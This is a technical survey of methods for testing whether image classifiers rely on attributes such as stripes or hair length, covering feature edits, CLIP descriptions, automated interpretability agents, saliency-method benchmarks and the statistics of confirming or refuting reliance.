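A feature's estimated effect is the amount of the feature in the picture multiplied by the score's sensitivity to it, as in the example of erasing a direction. To check the estimates, the researchers removed features in order of estimated effect. The score fell faster than when they removed features at random or ranked them with the Logit Lens, a popular method that compares a feature's direction with the label but ignores how active the feature is in the picture.

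Language models provide similar evidence. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compares predictions with what happened when the researchers switched off single features. Predictions based on derivatives got the direction of the change right far more often than predictions based on probes. Derivatives are therefore a good way to choose a few features to remove, and the tester can then measure the effect of removing them directly.

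Single features often matter little. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports suppressing eight selected features in an aircraft classifier, one at a time, on the 50 pictures in which each feature was most active. The score for the correct aircraft fell slightly, and more for one feature than for the others, but the predicted class never changed. The researchers conclude that the classifier's evidence is spread over many features and positions.

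That seems right, but it doesn't show that any particular attribute is unimportant, because several features may represent the same attribute. One feature could respond to striped fabric, another to striped animal coats and a third to fine parallel lines. A tester should remove all the features that respond to stripes at once, as the study of gender in CelebA did with its concepts. The tester should then compare the drop in score with the drop from removing the same number of other, equally active features.

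The test closest to the hair example is by Zaigrajew and colleagues, who changed individual features in CLIP's representation of CelebA faces to study gender bias in classifiers built on that representation. Changing a feature can add "long hair" to the representation of a man more cleanly than an image editor can add it to his picture, because the editor may also draw a beard. But if the feature was learned from photographs in which long-haired men have beards, it may also partly encode beards.

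### Describing attributes to models that match images with text

CLIP can classify pictures without training for the task. It converts the picture and a written label into two lists of numbers and scores the label by the cosine similarity between them. A user can therefore add attributes to the label, writing "a zebra, which has black and white stripes" instead of "a zebra".

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked a language model to list the visible features of each category and combined each feature with the category's name. The score for a category was the average over its descriptions:

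score = (1/*n*) Σ cos(picture, description *i*).

This improved accuracy on a range of datasets compared with using the name alone. It also seemed to explain each answer, since one can see which descriptions matched the picture best.

In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters, kept the category names, and got similar improvements on average. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from averaging over several versions of the label, not from matching attributes such as stripes. Specific descriptions may still help for some categories, but a gain in accuracy over the category name alone doesn't show that they do.

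To find out whether a description of stripes has any effect, a tester should compare it with a description of the same length that is wrong for zebras, such as "a zebra, which has brown spots". "A zebra, which has black and white stripes" may match a picture well only because it contains the word "zebra", so the tester should also score "black and white stripes" alone, on pictures of striped horses as well as zebras. If CLIP matches that phrase correctly, it can recognise stripes, but its score for "a zebra" may still not depend on them.

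Dreyer and colleagues found that CLIP's score for how well a picture matches a word often depends on features related to another meaning of the word, to one part of a compound name, or to writing in the picture. For example, CLIP might match "zebra" to a picture of a zebra crossing, which has stripes but no animal. These problems persisted in larger versions of CLIP. However, written labels were less affected by spurious cues in a particular dataset than linear classifiers trained on CLIP's representations of its pictures. One such classifier, tested on skin lesions, had learned to use features of the background, and correcting for them made it more robust. Two classifiers built on the same copy of CLIP can therefore rely on different attributes, so a test of one doesn't show which attributes the other uses.

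## Searching for attributes nobody suspected

Every test so far starts with a named attribute, such as stripes or hair length. But a classifier may use a cue that nobody has thought of, like the metal token on the pneumonia X-rays. Some methods search for candidate cues. StylEx and DiffEx do this by editing images, while others start from photographs, training data or written descriptions. Some of these methods never run the classifier, so they can show only a correlation in the data.

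### Asking people what images have in common

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, looked for units that matter to a network and asked people what those units respond to. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading images, because the units of such networks often respond to things that people can recognise. The last layer before the scores has 2,048 units, which they ranked for each category:

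importance = (average activation on images the network assigns to the category) × (weight of the unit in the category's score).

A unit with an average activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 to the category's raw score on average. The researchers took the five most important units for each of 232 ImageNet categories, or 1,160 in all.

For each unit, five paid workers saw the five photographs that activated it most, heat maps of those photographs, and versions altered to activate the unit even more. The altered versions help when a heat map covers two things. One map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered picture showed that the unit responded to the wires. The workers decided whether each unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. For 160 units in 93 categories, most workers chose a separate object or the background. All five units for "miniskirt",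 "seatbelt" and "space bar" were in this group.

Five photographs is a small sample, so Singla and Feizi checked these 160 units on more. For each unit, they ranked the category's training photographs by how strongly they activated it, took the top 65, and showed workers the first five and last five of those. For 152 units, most workers thought the heat maps highlighted the same thing in both sets.

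At this stage, the units are only candidates. Their weights show that the resistant network uses them, but people have guessed what they respond to, and a tester usually wants to know about a different classifier. To test reliance, the researchers therefore added noise to the highlighted regions and measured the accuracy of standard networks. For photographs of drakes, noise on any spurious region, such as the water, reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any region of the bird reduced it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 categories, noise on some spurious region reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some part of the object.

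These effects may be smaller in ordinary photographs, because the test used the pictures in which each unit was most active. The pictures also came from ImageNet's training set, which the standard networks had learned from.

For hair length, the bigger problem is the question the workers answered. Hair is part of a person, so they would probably assign a hair unit to the main object. Nobody would then flag the unit, even if a gender classifier relied on it heavily. Singla and Feizi also warn that their method may miss signals such as gender or race, which have no particular location in the picture. A tester could keep the procedure but ask the workers to name what the pictures share.

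### Keywords from misclassified images

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, used programs to do the naming. Their method, B2T, writes captions for the images of a category that the classifier got wrong and extracts the most common keywords. CLIP then measures how well each keyword fits the images:

keyword score = average similarity to misclassified images − average similarity to correctly classified images.

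The subtraction removes words that fit every image. For a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds, "bird" scored −0.09 among waterbirds and "bamboo forest" scored 3.61. For a blond-hair classifier trained on CelebA, "man" scored 1.06, because the classifier often failed to label blond men as blond. On ImageNet, "flower" was a keyword for ants that the classifier mislabelled as bees.

These keywords describe the classifier's mistakes, not just its training data, but the comparison is still observational. Blond men tend to have shorter hair than blonde women, so the classifier may have misclassified the men because their pictures show less blond hair. To find out, a tester would have to lengthen the men's hair without changing anything else. A keyword can also result from wrong labels. "Bee" was a keyword for misclassified flies because some of the pictures labelled "fly" showed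 bees.

The researchers support their score with a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's accuracy on images that match the keyword. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both numbers come from comparing the CLIP similarities of the same correctly and incorrectly classified images. They would correlate strongly even if CLIP matched the keyword to the wrong images.

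Retraining gives better evidence. Kim and colleagues used the keywords to sort the CelebA training images into groups, then trained a new classifier to do well on whichever group had the worst results. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 47.7% to 90.4%, about the same as with the dataset's own group labels (90.0%). The keywords evidently identified the right group, but this doesn't show which property of those images caused the mistakes.

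B2T can't find a cue that causes no mistakes in the available images. If every zebra in the collection stands on grass, a classifier that relies on grass will label them all correctly. For this reason, Singla and Feizi ignored errors when they chose their units.

The captions also have to mention the cue. Five captioning programs all produced "man", "forest" and "beach", but they differed on less obvious words such as "lake", so it helps to combine several. *ViG-Bias* (2024) modifies B2T so that the captions focus on regions highlighted by a visual explanation of the classifier. This should produce more relevant keywords if the explanation is right, but saliency maps can miss a cue that the classifier uses, as in the tennis racket example.

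### Counting attributes in the training data

BiasEdit, the method by Seo and colleagues that lists keywords for every training image, doesn't run the classifier at all when it looks for candidates. It first keeps the keywords that make a category more likely:

P(category | keyword) > P(category).

A keyword that occurs only once can pass this test by chance, so BiasEdit then chooses the one with the highest mutual information. This is the amount by which knowing whether the keyword applies reduces uncertainty about the category:

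mutual information = *H*(category) − *H*(category | keyword).

*H* is the entropy, which is 1 bit for an even choice between two categories and 0 if the category is certain.

Suppose a training set has 500 zebras and 500 horses, and "grassland" applies to 450 of the zebras and 100 of the horses. The mutual information between "grassland" and "zebra" is about 0.40 bits. For "snow", which applies to a single zebra, it is 0.001 bits. But "stripes" applies to every zebra and no horse, so it has the maximum, 1 bit, and BiasEdit would choose it as the bias. The method discards keywords that name the category, but not keywords for its defining attributes. A tester should therefore read down the list instead of taking only the first keyword.

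The result describes the training data. Seo and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which many pictures of pedestrians include a crosswalk. A classifier trained on that data could learn to use crosswalks, but the count doesn't show whether it has. Counting would also miss a case like the toothbrush classifier, which relied on people although toothbrushes and people weren't correlated in the data. However, counting works before anyone has trained a classifier, which is its advantage.

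### Searching with nothing but the scores

Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, consider a tester who has no images and can see only the probabilities that a classifier returns. UNBOX starts with a written description, uses a diffusion model to turn it into a picture, and records the classifier's probability for the category under investigation. It compares this probability with a running average of earlier ones and with a target. If the running average is 0.40, the latest probability 0.55 and the target 0.90, the search is improving but is still 0.35 short of the target.

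UNBOX converts these two numbers into short written instructions about whether the description is improving and how much to change it. One language model suggests changes, and another uses them to write a new description of at most 20 words. The cycle then repeats. UNBOX stores the descriptions that score above a threshold, extracts their words and phrases, and returns the highest-scoring ones. The researchers report that the results are competitive with those of methods that use a network's weights or training data.

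Here the classifier responds to the pictures, which is closer to a test of reliance than counting keywords. But each new description can change the whole scene. If "a zebra grazing on dry savanna at sunset" scores 0.99, we don't know whether the savanna or the sunset contributed anything. UNBOX also generates only one picture per description in each cycle, so a phrase may rank highly because one picture happened to score well. To check, the tester can remove one phrase at a time and generate many pictures of each version.

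| Method | What the tester needs | What a candidate shows before further tests |
|---|---|---|
| Salient ImageNet | Labelled images, a resistant network, paid workers | The resistant network uses a unit that people associate with the cue |
| B2T | Labelled images, the classifier's answers | Correlation with the classifier's mistakes |
| BiasEdit | Labelled training images | Correlation with the category in the data |
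| UNBOX | The classifier's probabilities, an image generator | High scores for whole pictures described with the cue |

### Agents that run their own experiments

In all four methods, someone still has to isolate the candidate attribute and measure its effect. An agent, a language model that can run other programs, can do some of this work. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, an agent built from the vision-language model GPT-4V. MAIA writes short programs that retrieve the highest-scoring ImageNet photographs, generate new pictures, or edit existing ones, for example by adding antelope horns to a horse. It can also have a second copy of GPT-4V describe the pictures without access to the earlier results.

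The researchers mostly used MAIA to describe what individual units in a network respond to. They tested whether each description predicted which new pictures would activate the unit, and MAIA's descriptions often did about as well as those of human experts. MAIA still needed human guidance, because it tended to look for evidence confirming its first idea and to draw conclusions from a few pictures.

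SAIA, the agent that Li and colleagues developed, adds a check of its own conclusions. It works as follows.

1. SAIA receives a classifier and a category, such as "teddy bear". It can look at the highest-scoring photographs in a large collection, and it lists attributes that might affect the score.

2. It generates pictures with and without each attribute, or edits existing ones, and reads the scores. It revises the list and continues until it reaches a conclusion, for example that the classifier prefers teddy bears in educational settings.

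3. A separate language model writes descriptions of ten pictures that should score high if this is right and ten that should score low. All of them include a teddy bear, but only the first ten include an educational setting.

4. An image generator makes the pictures, and the classifier scores them. If the averages of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA stops.

5. Otherwise, it examines the pictures that contradicted its prediction and starts again. In this example, the high scores went to teddy bears that a child was playing with, so SAIA's next hypotheses were about interaction with children instead of educational settings.

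SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds, each taking 10 to 20 minutes. The researchers set a limit of ten rounds, which costs about $3 per experiment. If no conclusion passes by then, SAIA returns the one that best matched the scores.

### A benchmark with planted reliance

Nobody knows in advance which attributes an ordinary classifier relies on, so Li and colleagues built 130 models with a planted reliance on a known attribute. The planted attributes fall into 18 types, including colours, materials, settings such as a beach or an office, the state of an object, and the gender or age of the person using it. About 30 of the models reverse a familiar association. For example, one apron detector responds more strongly to aprons worn by men. None of the types covers patterns, such as stripes, or properties of a part, such as hair length.

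Each model combines two existing programs. An object detector looks for the object, say a bird, and the model returns a low random score if the detector doesn't find one. If it does, a second program checks for the attribute, say a beach. The model returns the detector's full score if the second program finds a beach and a reduced score if it doesn't.

The paper is inconsistent about how large the reduction is. It says that the model multiplies the score by a number α when the attribute is missing, and also that a higher α means stronger reliance. These can't both be true, because multiplying by 0.9 hardly changes a score. An appendix describes an α of 1.0 as "no discount", which fits multiplication by α, but then reports that accuracy collapses when α rises above 0.5, which fits multiplication by 1 − α. For a bird with a detector score of 0.80 and no beach, the two readings give:

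| | Multiply by α | Multiply by 1 − α |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| α = 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.08 |

The second reading is more likely. The researchers call 0.9 the stronger setting, and SAIA's conclusions predicted the models' scores better at 0.9 than at 0.5, as expected if the reliance was stronger. The results for 0.5 don't depend on the reading, because a missing attribute halves the score either way.

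Even the weaker setting is therefore a large effect. A missing beach lowers the bird's score by 0.40, whereas hair length changed the "woman" score by only 0.02 in the invented example of make-up as a confounder. The benchmark can show whether SAIA finds strong dependences, but not whether it would detect one of a few hundredths. A real network may also mix many cues, while these models have an on-off dependence on one.

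### How well the agent did

Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives: an agent like MAIA without the final check, the best of ten such agents, and a method that only describes the highest-scoring photographs. They used GPT-4 to choose which of two descriptions was closer to the planted attribute. At the stronger setting, it chose SAIA's 59–62% of the time, depending on the alternative. This is a modest advantage, since the figure would be 50% if the descriptions were equally good. The comparison doesn't show how often SAIA's description was correct, because the better of two descriptions can still be wrong.

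The researchers also measured how often each description correctly predicted whether a new generated picture would score high or low. SAIA did better than all three alternatives and improved over successive rounds, which is partly expected because it revises its conclusions until they pass a very similar test. It did worse on models with reversed associations, and the researchers suspect that the underlying language model's prior associations limit which hypotheses it proposes. For the same reason, it might be hard for SAIA to detect that a gender classifier gives higher "man" scores to people with long hair.

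Ten more models, including the bench detectors from the first section, depended on two attributes each. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that required both (80%). In the five models where either attribute was enough, it found both in one model (20%), one attribute in another and neither in the other three. The agent without the final check never found both. With five models in each group, the 95% intervals are very wide, about 38–96% for the 80% result and 4–62% for the 20% result.

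Models that accept either of two attributes are harder to diagnose because either one is enough. For the bench detector of this kind, SAIA settled on traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, probably because such benches are often wooden. Li and colleagues also suspect that SAIA stops searching once it has found one attribute. A tester can then search again using only pictures that lack that attribute. For a zebra classifier that accepts either stripes or a zebra's build, if the first search finds stripes, the second would use only animals without them.

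Image generators also make mistakes. When Li and colleagues replaced half of SAIA's picture descriptions with blank ones, it detected the problem in 80% of those cases and changed its approach or ignored the pictures. A subtler problem is that their generator almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie". If every picture shows a man, an agent can't test whether the score depends on gender. When the researchers skewed the pictures toward men or toward women, SAIA still found that a tie detector relied on men, but it needed more rounds when most of the pictures showed men.

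### Classrooms and crosswalks

Li and colleagues then applied SAIA to two widely used models. SAIA concluded that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers, and that YOLOv8, an object detector they tested for autonomous driving, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. It also linked CLIP's scores for scientists to traditional laboratories and YOLOv8's scores for bikers to the angle of view.

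SAIA reached these conclusions from generated pictures, so the researchers also collected real pictures with and without each attribute. The table gives the average scores. CLIP's scores are similarities, which vary within a narrow range, so they can't be compared with YOLOv8's.

| Model and category | Generated, with attribute | Generated, without | Real, with attribute | Real, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
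| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.07 |

All the differences have the same direction in the real pictures as in the generated ones, which makes it less likely that the generator alone produced them. However, the difference for teachers shrinks from 0.05 to 0.02, and the difference for pedestrians doubles from 0.21 to 0.42. The researchers call this strong support, but they don't report the number of real pictures or a margin of error, so the 0.02 for teachers could be due to chance.

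The pedestrian result is too large to dismiss so easily, but it may have another cause. People on a crosswalk are often in full view in the middle of the road, while people elsewhere may be far away or half hidden behind parked cars. A detector that ignored crosswalks could therefore still give people elsewhere much lower scores. The generated pictures have a similar weakness. They are not counterfactual pairs, because each comes from its own description and shows a different person in a different scene. The evidence so far makes crosswalks a good candidate but doesn't show how much YOLOv8 relies on them.

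Teachers have no uniform, so a picture of one may contain little besides the classroom that identifies the job. A model that has to recognise teachers by sight may therefore be unable to avoid relying on classrooms.

### Testing a candidate on fresh images

A search picks out the attribute with the most striking result, and some results are striking by chance. Suppose a search compares 100 attributes, none of which affects the score, and each measured difference has a standard error of 0.02. The largest increase will typically be about 0.05, with an apparent 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.09. Someone who saw only that attribute would conclude that the classifier relies on it, but the expected difference in a new set of images is zero. For the same reason, the search will tend to overestimate the effect of an attribute that does matter.

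The tester should therefore write down the candidate attribute and the expected direction of its effect, then measure that effect on images that were not used in the search. If the images are photographs of people, they should show people who did not appear in the search images. If the tester measures ten candidates, each needs a stricter standard, such as a 99.5% interval instead of a 95% one.

SAIA makes new pictures for each check, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because it keeps trying until a conclusion passes. If each wrong conclusion had a 10% chance of passing its check, a search that tried up to ten wrong conclusions would accept one about 65% of the time. The last check is part of the search, so the tester needs to check the final conclusion on another set of pictures after the agent has stopped.

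Testing a candidate attribute on new images from the same source rules out chance, but a confounder may remain. For example, a generator that always puts people on crosswalks in the centre of the picture will do the same in new pictures, so position will still be confounded with the crosswalk. The candidate therefore needs the same tests as an attribute suspected from the start. For crosswalks, a tester could take new street photographs, paint out the white bars under the pedestrians and measure the change in YOLOv8's score. As a control, the tester could paint out an equal area of other road markings in the same photographs.

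## Deciding whether the results confirm or refute reliance

A tester can't judge a result without knowing how often the method that produced it is right. Researchers usually measure this by making a classifier rely on a known cue and checking whether the method detects it, as Li and colleagues did with SAIA. Most of these checks have tested saliency maps and other explanations of a trained network, and these methods have done poorly enough that a tester should not confirm or refute reliance from an explanation alone.

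### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. In one class of each collection, they added a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class with the cue. They called a network "spurious" if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. The results therefore describe very strong reliance, which should be the easiest kind to detect.

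They then compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlights only the cue. On their similarity scale, 1 means identical, and they considered values above 0.75 high. The table shows the results for pictures with the tag.

| Saliency method | Hands, network uses tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
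| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag almost as strongly when the network ignored it as when the network used it. For dogs, the gradient map of the network that ignored the tag was even closer to the ideal. A bright spot on a cue is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that cue. None of the four methods reliably detected the blur.

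TCAV did better. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms, but it also had trouble with the blur. When they tested only other concepts, the scores showed no sign of a problem.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who had not been told about possible spurious cues gave the spurious network a median rating of 3 if they saw an explanation and 4 if they saw none. The only group that rejected it, with a median of 2, had been told about possible spurious cues and saw TCAV scores. Explanations made people more cautious, but one type, a ranking of influential training pictures, also lowered the normal network's median from 4 to 3.

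*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal a cue nobody suspected. But an auditor rarely has a normal copy of the network to compare with the suspicious one.

### Forcing a network to use the cue

A network may ignore a cue planted in its training data, as in the experiment with coloured bars. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this problem by assigning random labels to photographs of two similar bird species and altering only the pictures with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or shifting the colours. The species no longer predicts the label, so a network that is right more than 95% of the time must be using the alteration.

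Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 passed that mark. A correct saliency map for these networks should place nearly all of its total saliency in the altered region. When the region covered 40% of the picture, SHAP, the best of five methods, placed 69% there on average, compared with 40% for a random map. The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than at showing that the network had used its absence.

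The researchers also kept some of the original labels, so that the bird was partly informative. Suppose 80% of the labels are original and the network is always right. The alteration alone raises accuracy from 50% to 100%, a gain of 50 points. The bird alone gives at most 80%, so adding the alteration to it gains at least 20 points. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which averages these two gains and so assigns the alteration at least 35 of the 50 points, or 70% of the credit. SHAP's maps followed this pattern for watermarks, but not for the other alterations.

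Zhou and colleagues recommend doing a "dry run" before testing the real classifier, by training one that is certain to use a known cue and checking that the planned method finds it. It makes sense to also test a classifier that can't benefit from the cue, because a method that always reports reliance would pass the first check.

### Birds with removable parts

Finding a cue is easier than measuring how much it matters. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) drew 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. They could remove a part by redrawing the bird without it, which leaves no grey patch where the part was. They also removed random parts in half of the training pictures so that the network would be used to missing parts.

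They removed each part in turn, recorded how far the score fell, and checked whether the explanation ranked the parts in the same order:

single-deletion score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (average rank correlation).

A score of 1 means the same order, 0.5 means no relation and 0 means the reverse order. For ResNet-50, five saliency methods scored between 0.53 and 0.59, which corresponds to correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. The highest score for any network was 0.79, by the RISE method on a vision transformer, but RISE scored 0.56 on ResNet-50.

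The same methods were much better at identifying which parts matter at all. ResNet-50 gave the same answer 94% of the time when given only the parts that Integrated Gradients marked as important. So a map can highlight the right parts even though its brightness doesn't measure how much each one matters. The order treated as correct is itself approximate, because removing parts one at a time understates the importance of redundant cues.

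### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A saliency map also can't highlight a cue that is missing from the picture. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square in the corner of training pictures of sheep, but not in those of cows. The classifier then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM, a common saliency method, highlighted the sheep in one of these pictures, which didn't reveal the square's role in the mistake.

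Their alternative looks for the cue in the training pictures. It calculates how the network's weights would have to change to reduce the error on the test picture, and does the same for each training picture. If the two changes point in similar directions, learning from that training picture helps with the test picture. The method then finds the pixels of the training picture that most affect this similarity. For the misclassified sheep, those pixels were in the red square.

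In a second experiment, Bacha and George varied the share of training pictures of dogs that had a patch from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, more of the most influential pixels fell inside the patch, although they checked only five test pictures for each share. The network began to mistake ships with a patch for dogs long before it stopped recognising dogs without one. Adding a cue to pictures of another category can therefore reveal reliance that you would miss if you only removed the cue from pictures of its own category.

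In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) compared two concept-based methods for facial attributes with the change in score after masking each attribute with a black patch. Across three networks, TCAV's rankings of the attributes correlated only weakly with the rankings from masking (0.19 to 0.32). Some of the disagreement may come from the black patches, which can change a score by themselves.

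A method that works on one type of network may fail on another. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 saliency methods on eight networks and found that the methods' rankings on convolutional networks don't reliably hold for transformers. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that no earlier method was reliable on every family of vision transformers. A dry run should therefore use the same type of network as the classifier under test.

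The planned test should also be run on weaker cues, to find the weakest it can detect. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which pictures of clothing are pasted onto photographs and a coloured patch, background or tint matches the class 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. With ten classes, chance would be 10%. However, *FunnyNodules* (2025), which provides drawings of lung nodules with adjustable attributes, warns that results on these artificial images don't transfer directly to real scans.

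### Writing the plan first

A tester who chooses the comparison after seeing the scores can usually find one that supports the expected answer. The tester should therefore write down the planned comparison before running the classifier.

1. The attribute is hair below the shoulders, compared with hair above the ears.

2. The smallest effect that matters is a change of 0.05 in the "woman" score. Hesse and colleagues ignored parts whose removal lowered the raw score by less than 5%, but it is better to base the limit on consequences. One could count how many people in the intended use score within 0.05 of the threshold and would therefore be at risk of a different answer.

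3. The comparison is the average difference within edited pairs, separately for women and men. The plan also says which edits to reject and on what grounds.

4. The control edit is an equally large change to something irrelevant, such as the colour of a jacket. It should go through the same editor and change about as many pixels by about as much.

Averaging score changes across pairs is important because edits sometimes go wrong. Chen and colleagues call an irrelevant feature spurious if changing it moves the score beyond a preset threshold in at least one pair. This test helps find failures, but if each pair has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold because of a faulty edit, 500 pairs will produce at least one such case 99% of the time.

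The control edit shows how much of the effect comes from changing the picture at all. If longer hair raises the score by 0.12 and a new jacket colour raises it by 0.04, the effect specific to hair is about 0.08. Bacha and George made a similar comparison to check their method. They kept either the 10% most influential pixels of a training picture or a random 10%, trained the network on the result for one step, and measured its error on a test picture. The influential pixels reduced the error by 0.073 more than the random ones, with a 95% interval from 0.030 to 0.116. This interval is probably too narrow, since their 1,000 pairs came from only 50 test pictures.

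### How many pairs to edit

The number of pairs depends on the smallest effect that matters and on how much the differences vary. Suppose the tester wants to detect an average change of 0.05 and the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.2. With a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, which is the chance of detecting a change of that size if it exists, the number is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 / 0.05)² = 7.84 × 16 ≈ 126 pairs.

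The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Detecting a change of 0.025 would take four times as many pairs. A pilot with about 30 pairs gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so it is safer to plan for a higher value. If the standard deviation turns out to be 0.3, the test needs 283 pairs.

Subtracting the control edit adds some variation. If its differences have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are unrelated to those of the main edit, the combined standard deviation is √(0.2² + 0.1²) = 0.22, and the number of pairs needed rises to 157. This counts only pairs that pass the visual check, so a tester whose editor fails half the time has to edit twice as many pictures.

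### Why "no significant difference" doesn't refute reliance

Suppose a tester edits only 20 pairs and finds an average change of 0.06 with the same standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.15. The result is not significant, but it is compatible with an effect three times the size that matters, so 20 pairs were too few to confirm or refute reliance.

No finite number of pictures can show that an effect is exactly zero, so to refute reliance, the tester has to show that any effect is too small to matter. Statisticians call this an equivalence test. If the whole 95% interval lies between −0.05 and 0.05, the tester can rule out an average effect large enough to matter. The usual version of the test uses a 90% interval, which is slightly less strict.

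An experiment large enough to detect an effect may be too small to refute one. With 126 pairs, the interval extends about 0.035 on either side of the average, so it fits between the limits only if the average is within 0.015 of zero. Even if the classifier doesn't use hair at all, this happens only about 60% of the time. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 169 pairs, or about 350 if the true effect is 0.02.

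A result can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. With 2,000 pairs, an average of 0.012 has an interval from 0.003 to 0.021, so the classifier responds to hair, but by less than the limit in the plan.

Published work sometimes blurs these distinctions. When a significance test found no difference between the TCAV scores of normal and spurious networks on unrelated concepts, Adebayo and colleagues took this as a sign of high similarity. They may be right, but the test doesn't establish that the scores are similar. Tokas and colleagues divide each attribute's average effect by its standard deviation, so that attributes they can't measure reliably get low scores. For example, an attribute with an average effect of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.40 scores 0.25, while one with an average effect of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04 scores 0.50. The first attribute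 scores lower because its measured effect is noisier, so its low score doesn't indicate weak reliance.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in the average. If the differences produced by hair edits vary much more than those from the control edit, the tester should look at the individual pairs before concluding that the classifier ignores hair.

### Testing many attributes

If a tester checks 20 attributes that have no effect, using independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Each combination of attribute, category and network layer counts as a separate test.

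The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With twenty tests, the level for each is 0.25%, which raises the number of pairs needed per attribute from 126 to about 239. Holm's method gives the same protection and detects more. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, until it reaches the first *p*-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of false alarms among the attributes it reports.

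For example, four attributes have *p*-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, and the significance level is 0.05. With Bonferroni, only the first is significant, because the limit is 0.0125. With Holm, the second is also significant, because its limit is 0.0167, but the third is not. With Benjamini–Hochberg, the first three are significant. Benjamini–Hochberg is suitable for finding candidate attributes, while Bonferroni or Holm is better for a final verdict.

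The claim that a classifier relies on none of the 20 attributes needs no correction for multiple comparisons. All 20 intervals must lie between the limits for the claim to succeed, so one false result isn't enough by itself.

A tester can also reduce the number of edits by screening attributes on existing images. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers by looking at examples in which the cue is present but the correct label isn't the one the cue suggests. For hair length, these would be images of long-haired men. If the classifier labels them as women significantly more often than it does short-haired men, the tester goes on to edit hair length. An attribute may fail the screen because there were too few images, so the tester shouldn't report it as refuted.

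### When the tests disagree

| Result | Likely explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scores differ between groups of photographs, but the edit has no effect | A confounder | Refuted at the chosen size, if the edit's interval lies between the limits |
| The edit has an effect, but masking the attribute has no more effect than masking something else | Other cues replace a hidden attribute but don't outweigh a contrary one | Confirmed, if the control edit has little effect |
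| A probe finds the attribute, but erasing it has no effect | The network doesn't use it, or the erasure was incomplete | Undecided until a new probe can no longer find it |
| The edit has an effect in one category only | The classifier combines cues, or the scores have little room to move | Confirmed for that category |
| The control edit has the same effect | A reaction to editing, or to any large change | Not confirmed |

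If a group difference disappears in edited pairs, the tester should first check that the edit visibly changed the attribute. The two results may also come from different images, so it helps to recalculate the group difference using only the original images that were edited successfully.

Editing an attribute and masking it can give different results. For example, a "woman" score might be 0.90 with long hair, 0.88 with the hair masked and 0.70 with the hair edited to be short. Masking the hair removes evidence, but the face makes up for it. Short hair adds evidence for "man". The definition of reliance compares the attribute's presence with its absence, so the edit is the more relevant test here.

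Erasure can fail because the tester erased the wrong feature. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that accurate linear probes often rely heavily on features that merely accompany a concept. If a probe for stripes has learned to detect savanna instead, erasing its direction would leave the information about stripes intact. Even completely erasing the stripes can have no effect on the prediction if the classifier can identify the animal from its outline.

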